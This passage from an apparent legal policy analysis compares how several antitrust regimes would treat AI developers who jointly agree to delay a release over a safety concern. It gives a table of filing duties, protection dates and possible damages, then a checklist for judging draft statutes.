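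Under the certificate law, revocation would come too late. The developers must promptly report the error, but the government cannot revoke the certificate until 30 days after it sends them written notice. If it sends the notice on day 45, the certificate lasts until at least day 75, but the delay ends on day 60. Customers could still sue for their actual losses. Under the prior-approval law, the Attorney General could refuse approval on day 45. But if the error came to light on day 46, that law would need a quick way to withdraw an approval.

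### Results

The sums below leave out legal fees and interest.

| | No statute | NCRPA | 2026 bill | Certificate law | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers file | Nothing | Notification by day 90, for the research only | Notice before starting | Application | Agreement and evidence |
| First day of protection for the delay | None | None | Day 0 | Day 40 at the earliest | Normally day 45 |
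| Who can stop it | A court, if an enforcer or private plaintiff sues | Same | A court, if the defense fails or the delay increases overall risk | Commerce or the Attorney General, by refusing; a court | The Attorney General, by refusing |
| What the developers must prove | A benefit to competition, if the court will hear it | Same | Good faith and exclusive purpose | The harm to competition is reasonably necessary | Same as certificate law |
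| Possible damages if they start on day 0 | $600 million | $600 million | Nothing or $600 million | $400 million to $467 million | $450 million |
| Possible damages if they wait for protection | Not applicable | Not applicable | No wait needed | Nothing to $200 million | Nothing |
| Change it handles worst | Unreal danger | Unreal danger | Price email; extensions | Unreal danger | Extensions |

### A checklist for judging a draft

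1. Would the agreement be unlawful without the statute? If not, agency guidance may be enough.
2. Does the protection cover the restriction itself, or only the research around it?
3. On what day does protection begin, and what could the companies owe for the days before?
4. Who can stop the agreement, on what grounds, and could they do so before it ends?
5. Does the draft tell officials and courts how to weigh safety against competition, and limit that instruction to this statute? One of the Chamber's experts feared that accepting one benefit unrelated to competition would invite many others.
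6. Could one employee's email turn a complete defense into treble damages?
7. What is the most that the smallest participant could owe, after the others settle?
8. What must the companies show to extend a delay, and will they have the evidence by the filing deadline?
9. If the danger proves unreal, who must report it, and how soon does the protection end?
10. How does a developer outside the agreement get the safety warning, and can it join?
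11. When do customers learn of the delay, and how long do they then have to sue?
12. Which state and foreign claims remain?
13. What happens to a delay that is still running when the statute expires?
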